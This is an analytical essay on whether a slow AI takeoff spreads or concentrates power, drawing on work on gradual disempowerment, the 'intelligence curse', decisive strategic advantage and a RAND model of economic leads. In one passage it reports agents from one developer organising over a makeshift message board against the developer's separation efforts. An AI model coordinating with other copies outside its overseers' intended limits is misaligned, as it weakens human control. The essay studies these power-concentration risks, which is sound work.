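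A hospital chain might save $100 million a year by using the best lab's AI for scheduling, billing and reading scans, or $95 million by using a second lab's. Serving the chain would cost either lab $10 million a year. The second lab could lower its price to $10 million without losing money, which would leave the chain $85 million better off. The best lab therefore could not charge much more than $15 million. At that price, it would make a profit of $5 million and the chain would keep $85 million.

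Now suppose the second lab is so far behind that its AI would save the hospital chain only $30 million. The chain would gain $20 million by buying that AI for $10 million, so the best lab can charge almost $80 million for its own. The best lab's AI and the hospitals are the same as before, but the best lab now gets most of the gain.

The chain does well in the first case because it owns things a lab cannot easily copy, including operating licences, buildings, patient records and contracts with insurers. A carmaker with factories, dealers and safety approvals is in a similar position. Both also need to be able to switch AI suppliers. If the chain rebuilds all its systems around one lab's AI and leaving would cost $50 million, the lab can raise its price by up to roughly that much when the contract is renewed.

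Slow progress helps incumbents because trailing AI suppliers stay close enough to the leader to offer a real alternative, and because incumbents have time to try several suppliers before committing to one. Even then, incumbents may not keep the gains for long. If every hospital chain buys the same AI and competes for the same insurers, much of the saving will end up as lower prices.

### Time to form a coalition

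Rivals who cannot match the leader individually may be able to do so together. In 2026 the investor Gavin Baker and two Anthropic figures, Sholto Douglas and chief executive Dario Amodei, publicly discussed whether a single company could come to dominate. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an online post responding to that discussion, argues that to become an "AI hegemon", an actor must reach "escape velocity", a self-sustaining threshold of power, before the actors it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and respond. The post argues that a ten-year transition to superintelligence is much less likely to produce a hegemon than one lasting less than four years.

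The faster capability grows, the shorter the lead needed to outweigh a coalition of rivals. Suppose four rivals are equally far behind the leader and their strengths simply add up. The leader outweighs all four together once it is more than two doublings ahead, which makes it more than four times as capable as each of them. Two doublings take two years if capability doubles every year, but only two months if it doubles every month. Recruiting four more such rivals would not help the coalition much, because the leader would then need only one more doubling. Real coalitions are also weaker than the sum of their members, who argue over costs and have reasons to make separate deals with the leader.

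The post takes Anthropic's revenue as an early sign. It rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, doubling about every two months. At that pace it would pass $1 trillion within another year. But Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's quarterly growth had slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent, a doubling time of more than five months. Revenue is also an imperfect measure, since a lab could gain power from a model it never sells.

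The post also describes the beginnings of a coalition. Meta has started a price war, and the largest AI companies have come together over open-weight models, which anyone can download. The post interprets the latter move as symbolically directed at Anthropic. It interprets Anthropic's disputes with the American government as an attempt to reassert state power over AI companies. These actors may just be pursuing their own interests, but a price war limits what the leader can charge even if nobody planned it as a defence.

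The post cites as historical support Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, which moved quickly at first and lost once their expansion slowed and their enemies combined. Time did help Napoleon's enemies, but so did his mistake of invading Russia. Three coalitions against his empire collapsed between 1805 and 1809, and the one that defeated him in 1813 and 1814 formed after he had lost most of an army in Russia.

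The United States and the Soviet Union, whose wartime alliance the post calls its best example, did not unite against a common threat until both had been attacked. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and became its enemy only when Germany invaded in 1941. The United States entered the war after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it. An AI company that sells useful products and attacks nobody would not give its rivals such a clear reason to unite. Japan also lost in large part because the American economy was much larger than its own from the start.

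All three of these powers lost, so they cannot show how often coalitions fail. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC. The rivals had plenty of time to unite and had repeatedly formed alliances against Qin over the previous century, but they could not stay united.

A coalition can weaken a leading power without fighting it. *AI driven concentration of power* describes how Britain's control of information eroded as other states recognised the risk of depending on a foreign hub. Britain kept its advantage as long as the alternatives were expensive or inferior. Countries that depend on American or Chinese AI could pay for slightly worse AI that nobody can cut off. This would take years, and they would have to start before they needed it.

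The historical record gives the coalition argument moderate support at best. Time makes resistance possible, but the threatened parties need a reason not to settle separately with the power that threatens them. They also have to notice the danger, which is harder when it comes from an unreleased model than from an army crossing a border.

### Copies of one AI may cooperate better than rival firms

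Organisations have historically become harder to run as they grow. Managers lose track of what staff are doing, departments pursue their own aims, and buying a service eventually costs less than providing it in-house. These problems limit the size of firms and leave room for competitors. The hegemon post already predicted that AI would reduce these problems, because agents can communicate so quickly.

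A commenter on the post added that copies of the same AI, or different AIs from the same developer, can probably coordinate better with one another than with AIs from other companies. Another said this would be true both of AIs that simply obeyed orders, because copies could delegate to each other, and of AIs that shared good values, because they could trust each other. The post's author agreed that they had missed the first point. In 2026, OpenAI agents organised themselves over a makeshift message board, which suggests that AIs from one developer can cooperate even when the developer has tried to keep them apart.

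This weakens the case for many rivals because it removes a disadvantage of being large that used to protect smaller firms, and it gives customers a reason to choose the most widely used AI. If the hospital chain's insurer and suppliers all use one lab's agents, contracts and payments may go more smoothly when the chain uses them too. The second lab's product might then be worth much less to the chain than its $95 million saving suggests.

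However, every large lab can run copies of its own AI, so better coordination within each lab helps big labs against small firms but doesn't clearly help the leader against the next lab. Labs could also agree on common standards for their agents, which Hanson lists among the things that narrow a winner's lead. Copies may also share weaknesses, so a rival that found a way to deceive one could perhaps deceive them all.

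### Buying or bypassing the incumbents

Incumbents keep their advantage only if AI labs need what the incumbents own. A rich enough lab could buy those assets outright, for example by acquiring a hospital chain. Large technology firms can also buy into newcomers that might have competed with them. Frey notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have all acquired stakes in promising AI start-ups. Many companies still exist, but these stakes leave fewer of them independent.

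A lab can also bypass an incumbent and serve some of its customers directly. It might offer medical advice online, for example, and leave hospitals with surgery and emergency care. How much business a lab can take this way depends on which of the incumbent's assets AI can reproduce. Billing software and customer service are easy to reproduce, a brand is harder, and an operating licence depends on a government. Incumbents can lobby to keep licensing rules strict, and Frey warns that they use licensing requirements and longer patents to shut out new competitors. Rules that protect a hospital chain from the leading lab may also keep out better hospitals.

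If AI eventually makes it cheap to design and build factories, physical assets will also protect their owners less. Teece's argument therefore applies best to the early and middle parts of a slow takeoff, when AI is useful in many industries but cannot yet replace most of what those industries own.

### Few rivals at the top and many people below

"Many rivals" can describe very different worlds. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly", where a few AIs compete in a fairly stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world, where almost countless AIs trade in a market or struggle to survive. It points out that capitalism continues in a recognisable form only if many independent agents trade peacefully under existing governments, laws and property rights.

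A slow takeoff could easily end in an oligopoly. According to the hegemon post, if OpenAI stays level with Anthropic, the most likely hegemon is a combination of groups within the American government and a few critical groups of developers at the two companies. Rivalry would then have prevented either company from winning, but it would not have spread power very far.

Even if power is spread fully among many rivals, the result could be bad for most people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have the usual drawbacks of technology in capitalist societies, including inequality. Competition between labs lowers the price the hospital chain pays for AI, which also makes it cheaper to replace the clerks who handle its bills. The chain gains bargaining power over both its suppliers and its clerks.

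## The view that ordinary people lose leverage at any speed

Competition between AI labs doesn't protect a hospital's billing clerks if every lab sells software that can replace them. Some writers think most people will eventually be replaceable in the same way. Ordinary people have influence largely because employers, governments and armies need them, and on this view they will lose it once machines can do the same work. A fast takeoff could cause this within a few years, perhaps with one lab in charge. In a slow takeoff, it would happen job by job while companies and states continued to compete with each other.

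*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for this view. Its scenario needs no sudden jump in AI ability and no AI that plots against people. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" may still mean only a few years.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues describe two things that keep large institutions working roughly in people's interest. People steer them openly by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so an economy or a state cannot survive if it ruins its people. This dependence may matter even more than elections, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

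In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers. Most people have money to spend because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work instead, companies will have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Employers must also pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human staff, but face few equivalent requirements for AI. People who expect AI to take over an occupation may not train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI before it can do the whole job.

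The loss could be relative or absolute. In a relative loss, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In an absolute loss, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming. A relative loss requires little more than present incentives continuing. An absolute loss also requires governments to be unable or unwilling to step in.

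Governments have had to offer people something in return for taxes, military service and everyday cooperation. A government that mistreats the population its soldiers come from also risks a mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated police and soldiers would weaken this restraint, while better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. Laws might also become so complicated that citizens needed an AI to read them.

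Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Harmful ideologies have always needed living believers, so the most ruinous ones tended to die out with the communities that adopted them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas that have no believers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts and news stories became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm so far has been small. Companies still earn their money from human attention, so most of what AI produces has to appeal to people, even if in ways that are bad for them.

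### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these institutions have on each other can do harm as easily as it can correct problems. If workers lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, and citizens could vote out a government that neglects them. But for decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. A company that saves money by replacing its staff with AI can likewise spend some of it on lobbying for rules that make replacement easier, and then save more.

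Repairs can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a country replaces lost wages with a monthly payment funded by taxing AI firms. Its citizens have money again, but the government no longer depends on them for support, so they can't put pressure on it by refusing to work or pay tax. The government, however, can put pressure on them by stopping the payments. The payments make the economy fairer, but they leave citizens dependent on the state continuing to treat them well.

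This is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the links between profits, influence and replacement are. If extra profits buy only a little extra influence, the cycle of lobbying and replacement will fade out. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out organised opposition, changes of attitude and open conflict, all of which have redirected earlier technologies.

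### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base a similar warning on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded mainly by oil has much less need for its people's taxes, and the same would be true of a government funded mainly by AI.

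If a state spends $150,000 on a child's schooling, the schooling raises the child's lifetime earnings by $600,000, and the state taxes those earnings at 30 percent, it gets back $180,000, which is more than it spent. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $200,000, the state gets back only $60,000 and loses money on the schooling, even though the school is as good as before and parents want it just as much. Drago and Laine make the same argument in reply to people who say that parents will always prefer human teachers. They agree, but ask who will have a reason to fund the schools.

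They expect AI to be worse than oil, partly because oil runs out, which gives countries such as Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries. An oil state also still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, whereas AI and robots could eventually do all of those jobs.

The historical record is more mixed than the word "curse" suggests. These figures come from The Intelligence Curse:

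| Country | Income from resources | Political order | How people fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 30 percent of state revenue | Democracy | An oil fund worth over $300,000 per person |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | About a third of state revenue | Long history of war and authoritarian rule | 73.5 percent lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |
| Oman | Slightly over $8,000 per person a year | Autocracy | Early deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
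| Equatorial Guinea | Similar to Oman | Autocracy | Early deaths per thousand births fell from 263 in 1971 to 109 in 2010 |

Norway and the Congo depend on resources to a similar degree, so dependence alone can't explain why their people live so differently. The Congo has also suffered terrible wars, and its $24 trillion in minerals is still in the ground, so it brings in no income. One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* rejects the standard account of the resource curse altogether.

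Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, since both were poor autocracies in the 1970s and later had similar resource income per person. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they fear a revolt and otherwise keep the money. If they are right, Omanis got hospitals without a vote or much taxation because their ruler had reason to fear them. An automated army would give rulers much less to fear, and so less reason to provide welfare. Drago and Laine add that rulers who share wealth out of fear can stop once the fear has passed.

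Whether democracy or the money comes first also seems to matter. According to The Intelligence Curse, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already quite democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, and had an honest bureaucracy and an active press long before it found oil. Today's rich democracies likewise became democratic before advanced AI.

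Rose Hadshar, the Forethought researcher who wrote 80,000 Hours' article on power concentration, finds this only partly reassuring. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she noted that oil supplies about 70 percent of revenue in the Gulf states and about 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea, but only 30 percent in Norway. She expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually, and Norway's experience doesn't show how a democracy would cope with that. Timor-Leste is more encouraging. It has held competitive elections since independence in 2002 while oil and gas paid for most of its budget, though it still needs human soldiers and officials.

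The comparison therefore suggests only that governing badly is easier when a state's wealth doesn't depend on its citizens, and that strong institutions can prevent bad government if they exist before the wealth arrives. By 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so they probably lack that protection.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country. Even if AI firms had paid all of those taxes, the average OECD country would have depended on them far less than Norway depends on oil.

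### Losing influence without a coup

Hadshar takes deliberate seizures of power seriously, but thinks gradual changes in wealth and in people's ability to understand events may matter as much. She worries most about combinations of these. In the America she imagines, elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Hardly anybody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best state payments. Most people are getting richer and have little to complain about, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

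An AI workforce could also make it easier to turn money into power. A billionaire could pay for more computers and run more copies of the AI, instead of finding and organising people with the right skills.

Some of the dangers Hadshar describes, such as a company secretly building a robot army, need a very fast takeoff. But a government could lose interest in its taxpayers without one, perhaps only after a long period of gradual automation. She thinks manipulation could matter more in a slow takeoff, because influencing what a whole society believes takes time. In the fictional Apex AI story from 80,000 Hours, the president wants to block a merger between two AI companies, and the government's AI models predict that this would wreck the economy. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers get persuasive arguments for the merger, usually from models made by one of the two companies, and the president's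 proposal fails without anyone having to silence its supporters.

Much of this is conjecture, and 80,000 Hours calls manipulation the least studied of the dangers it discusses. Estimates of the overall risk also differ. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But that comparison depends on how the categories are defined. Hadshar's oligarchs would count as power concentration, although most people in her story lose their influence gradually. If companies let AI make more and more of their decisions until no human was really in charge, that would be gradual disempowerment without any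 ruling group. Hadshar doesn't think it matters much whether people or AIs end up with the power.

### Why a slow loss may be harder to resist

Ordinary people may lose leverage gradually through decisions that are all sensible, with no particular day or culprit to point to as there would be in a coup. A tax office adopts AI because it makes fewer mistakes, a court uses it to clear a backlog of cases, and a ministry has it draft regulations because tired officials drafted them badly. Citizens would find it hard to object to any one of these changes, because they would be defending worse service.

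The early effects may also be welcome. Kulveit and colleagues include an illustrative path on which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. The sources of tax revenue could also shift without causing alarm. Suppose taxes on people's work and spending supply 80 percent of a government's revenue, and this share falls by three percentage points a year. It would reach 50 percent after ten years without any single year looking like a crisis, although a 30-point fall in one year would make headlines.

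A slow takeoff also gives leaders more time to stop believing in sharing power. In the interview, Hadshar agrees that governments might keep caring for economically useless citizens out of conviction, but says later leaders could lose that conviction once it no longer served their interests. By the same reasoning, people who came to power in a fast takeoff would at least have grown up in a society that needed its citizens.

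However, ten years include two or three national elections. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* recommends stronger unions, a say for workers in how employers use technology, taxes that do not penalise hiring, and antitrust action against AI companies. These measures take years to introduce, which a slow takeoff would allow. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people could not deal with such problems as they appear. Jedlička thinks conflict may even come before the technology. Just as depositors can bring down a healthy bank because they expect it to fail, people who expect AI to make them powerless might revolt while they are still needed. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

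Some workers may even gain leverage for a while. Hadshar notes that manual work is hard to automate, so builders and electricians could become more valuable while office workers lose their jobs. These tradespeople could use that period to demand lasting protections. But people would have the most bargaining power when the danger was hardest to see. By the time most voters had lost their jobs, a general strike would no longer be a threat.

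In a working democracy, a slow takeoff therefore seems more likely to help ordinary people than to hurt them, if voters act early and ask for more than money. A payment that parliament approves every year is easier to take away than shares in people's own names or a constitutional right. In an autocracy, extra years may mostly give the ruler time to automate the police.

### Votes, property and better tools

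Pensioners and unemployed people can vote, so the right to vote clearly doesn't depend on being productive. Hadshar accepts that political power also has other foundations, such as the belief that everyone deserves a say. But she points out that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, that Russia holds elections but isn't a democracy, and that beliefs could change quickly once AI produces most of what people read. Pensioners are also a minority in countries that workers fund and defend. Their example shows that a society will respect the rights of some unproductive people, but it doesn't show that this would continue if almost everyone were unproductive. It is still evidence that people could keep their rights, since many voters expect to grow old and will defend the rights they will need.

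Property might protect people even if their work is worth nothing. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) accepts that humanity could live as a class of owners on the output of an AI economy, but doesn't expect this to happen by default if that economy is competitive. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the economy will become too fast and complicated for human owners to follow. That alone needn't ruin them, since most shareholders today receive dividends with little idea of what their companies are doing. The greater weakness is that property rights depend on courts and police to enforce them. Owners who couldn't vote out a hostile government might soon lose their shares, and people who own nothing wouldn't have this protection at all.

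Competition gives firms a reason to court customers and parties a reason to court voters, but Drago and Laine argue that firms court only people who have money. If most people lose their incomes, cafés will close while landlords and energy companies grow rich from selling to AI companies and the state. A party can still win votes by promising to tax AI companies and share the proceeds, but The Intelligence Curse warns that a country that did this could fall behind countries that didn't. That would limit what even a responsive government could offer, unless several countries agreed to tax AI at similar rates.

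*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could give people more control over their situation, because AI that truly shared human aims could decide more wisely than selfish and closed-minded humans. Kulveit and colleagues reply that an AI can do exactly what its immediate user wants while society as a whole ends up worse off. For example, ten thousand companies could each have an AI that faithfully raises profits, and together those AIs could put most people out of work.

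Finally, AI could make individuals stronger. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can already use AI to help her write a letter to her landlord. 80,000 Hours suggests that competition could give consumers steadily better models and make direct democracy more practical. Hadshar hopes AI tools will also help large groups organise, but she expects the richest companies and governments to keep better models, more data and far more computing power. A good AI adviser can also help a clerk argue for her job, but it can't restore the leverage that comes from being hard to replace.

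The Intelligence Curse draws an ancient parallel which suggests that the balance would depend on how widely available the technology is. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. An AI model that anyone can download is a little like iron, but running millions of copies of it takes data centres, which are scarcer and so more like bronze.

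## Does an early lead grow or shrink?

A one-month lead is a bigger advantage when progress is faster, but only if the leader is still a month ahead when progress speeds up. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leader could keep its lead even through a slow, continuous ("soft") takeoff. He later found a mistake in the argument that is easy to make in any discussion of AI leads.

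Kokotajlo started from Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He observed that over the past 300 years, military technology improved so quickly that the strongest country could sometimes have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A country 30 years ahead of everyone else would therefore have had a decisive strategic advantage. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would gain such an advantage.

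The leader would stay ahead by hoarding ideas. It can use its own secret ideas as well as everything published, so it can have more to work with than any rival, even if the rest of the world together invents more than it does. Secrets get out through leaks, spies and products that others can copy. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because both would still depend on people and human institutions. He also did not expect more pressure to sell products, since investors already let AI companies lose money for years. He thought one company could guard its ideas better than an entire economy such as England's, which had failed to keep its early industrial machines secret.

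Kokotajlo explained his mistake in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead in secret ideas as if it were a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 12 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 4 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone then innovates ten times faster, the follower gains 40 ideas a year and catches up on those 12 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 120 secret ideas, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace. Kokotajlo had assumed that a three-year lead would last, without explaining how the leader would get the other 108 ideas.

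The leader's new ideas could come mostly from its own research. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are instead public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance grows only a little, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as it would have been to stretch one to 30 years in the twentieth century.

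Even after this retraction, Kokotajlo still thought a company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff of several years began. Labs that keep their best models to themselves are moving in that direction, because more of their progress then comes from tools nobody else has.

### Economies that grow faster as they get bigger

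Christiano agreed, to Kokotajlo's surprise, that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether a country could get that far ahead through economic growth alone.

Economies today grow roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one stays larger by the same factor forever. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work. A country could then use its output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. He illustrates this with the formula

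*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1.0, the follower starts with 0.8, and *k* is 0.05. The leader initially grows at 5 percent a year and the follower at 4 percent.

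| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output divided by follower's | Same ratio under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 19 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 6 | 1.25 |

In year 20 the leader's output would become infinite, so the formula can only describe growth before physical limits slow it down. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

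The two economies in the table are like Kokotajlo's two cars. The follower reaches the leader's starting output in year 5 and the leader's year-19 output in year 24, so it is always five years behind. The leader gets further ahead in output only because five years brings more and more growth. If the follower can copy some of that growth, the gap in time will shrink, and the ratio of their outputs may then stop rising.

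### Trade and foreign suppliers

The first problem Davidson raises with his own argument is that countries trade. If two countries trade freely, they grow more like one large economy than like two separate ones. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

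Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output by leading in AI. He points to Britain's eightfold rise during the Industrial Revolution and says a similar increase would give the United States about 70 percent. The comparison only makes sense for the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, because a country that already produces a quarter of the total cannot increase its share eightfold. That ratio is now about one to three, and eight times that would be eight to three, or a 73 percent share. China could pass 50 percent instead if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

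No country makes everything it needs. Chipmaking, for example, depends on firms in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced machines for printing chips. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. It might consider lasting dominance worth a few weeks or months of slower growth.

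That answer depends on the losses being roughly equal. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and its output falls to a third of its earlier level, while the other countries' output falls only to two thirds because they kept the most important suppliers. The leader would then have about 43 percent of world output, and the others could outgrow it.

He also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being outgrown next. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He does not find this argument very convincing, because a shared ideology might hold a bloc together and a national government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

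### Copying and attempts to stop it

Davidson is most troubled by the objection that rivals can copy the leader. Japan, South Korea and China grew faster than the United States for decades, partly because they could adopt technologies others had already developed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph showing that it scored better with more computing time to think. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

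To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. The AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. An American system might show German workers how to build advanced robots in an existing German factory, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. If several American labs competed for the factory's business, the German owners might keep most of the gains.

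Davidson therefore concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss and made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He writes that this might happen if a small group that had seized power ordered such an effort, or if a US-led bloc extended today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

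Kokotajlo replied that copying would mostly be too slow to matter. If China were progressing at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart, understand and copy a Chinese product, so their version would be obsolete by the time they finished it.

Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI as well. Copying starts with clues that the inventor did not have, so he saw no reason for AI to speed it up less than inventing. He and Kokotajlo turned out to be imagining different followers. Kokotajlo's was about six months behind in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, and its AI would speed up research about a hundred times less than the leader's. Davidson accepted that such a follower might well be too slow.

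How well copying works depends on how far behind the follower is. A follower a few weeks behind can copy with tools almost as good as the leader's, but in a very fast takeoff, one that is six months behind may not understand what it is trying to copy. Followers can also use AI bought from others. For example, if two American labs compete for German customers, they may sell German firms the AI systems those firms need to copy American products.

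The two also disagree about what happens after software progress slows. Davidson thinks followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's and could still catch up if robots and factories took years to multiply. Kokotajlo expects software and industrial growth to overlap, so that within six months the leader might already own more than half of the world's useful machinery.

Davidson calculated how fast that industrial growth would have to be for a single company to outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI buys $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and has nine months before anyone matches its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in those nine months. If it doubles once a year, as Davidson first estimated for the period just after human-level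 AI, it reaches only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because a software explosion would have produced much better AI by the time the nine months began. He still thinks it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim something nobody can copy. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that took most of the rest while it was ahead would keep that energy even after others had learned everything it knew. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the energy, since other countries would have good reason to object.

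### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson's formula contains one kind of feedback and no copying. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), written for RAND, includes both feedback and copying in a model of two competing countries or blocs. The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. These gaps determine the difference in income per person. When investment is slow to adjust, a fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories, also contributes.

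Each gap affects the others. Better AI is easier to put to use, and using it widely produces experience that improves it further. Higher income pays for more hardware, and more hardware allows wider use. Working against all this are copying, saturated markets and the follower's own investment. For the quality of AI, the model can be written as

*yearly change in technology gap = temporary head start + feedback × technology gap + learning × deployment gap*

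The head start fades after a few months or years, and the remaining terms then determine whether the lead grows or shrinks. The feedback matters most. If it is negative, copying outweighs any advantage good AI gives in developing better AI. At −0.14, a technology gap halves about every five years if nothing else affects it. If the feedback is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve faster than the follower can copy. At +0.14, the gap doubles about every five years. Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, so doubling a gap means squaring the ratio. If the leader's technology starts out twice as good as the follower's, it would be four times as good after five years and sixteen times as good after ten.

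A lead can also grow when the feedback is negative. Suppose the gaps in technology and deployment would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year on their own. If hardware is plentiful, the lead still grows when the learning effect multiplied by the effect of better technology on deployment is more than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. For example, the lead grows if both effects are 0.3, because their product is 0.09, but fades if both are 0.1, because their product is 0.01.

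The leader can extend its lead even when a chip shortage stops it from using its AI as widely as it would like, because it can spend its extra income on more hardware. Suppose the technology gap fades at 0.15 a year and the hardware gap at 0.25. If the effect of income on hardware is 0.05, the learning effect has to be above 0.6 for the lead to grow. If the effect of income on hardware is 0.1, which Sytsma equates with wartime levels of spending, a learning effect of about 0.23 is enough.

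Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. He divided the runs among eight scenarios, which combined four lengths of head start with investment that responds either quickly or slowly to higher productivity.

| Head start | Lead fades, fast investment | 100-fold income gap within 20 years, fast investment | Lead fades, slow investment | 100-fold income gap within 20 years, slow investment |
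|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but barely changes how often the lead fades, because in this model only the strengths of the feedbacks determine whether a lead grows.

In the remaining runs, the lead grew but did not reach a factor of 100. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages too, although the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. The trailing country would have little reason to consider itself beaten by a gap of that size.

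Altogether, 2,024 runs reached a 100-fold gap, and 1,942 of them, or 96 percent, had positive feedback in AI progress. Those runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Among the other 82 runs, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and only two on the development flywheel.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

About half of Sytsma's runs ended in extreme dominance, but he warns against reading his results as forecasts. He chose wide ranges for his inputs to find out which combinations matter. He drew the feedback value evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and five eighths of that range is above zero, so most runs had self-reinforcing AI progress.

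About 2,500 of the runs should have had positive feedback, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78 percent) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so. A reader who instead gave positive feedback a 20 percent chance, but kept Sytsma's other assumptions, would expect a 100-fold gap in about 20 percent of runs.

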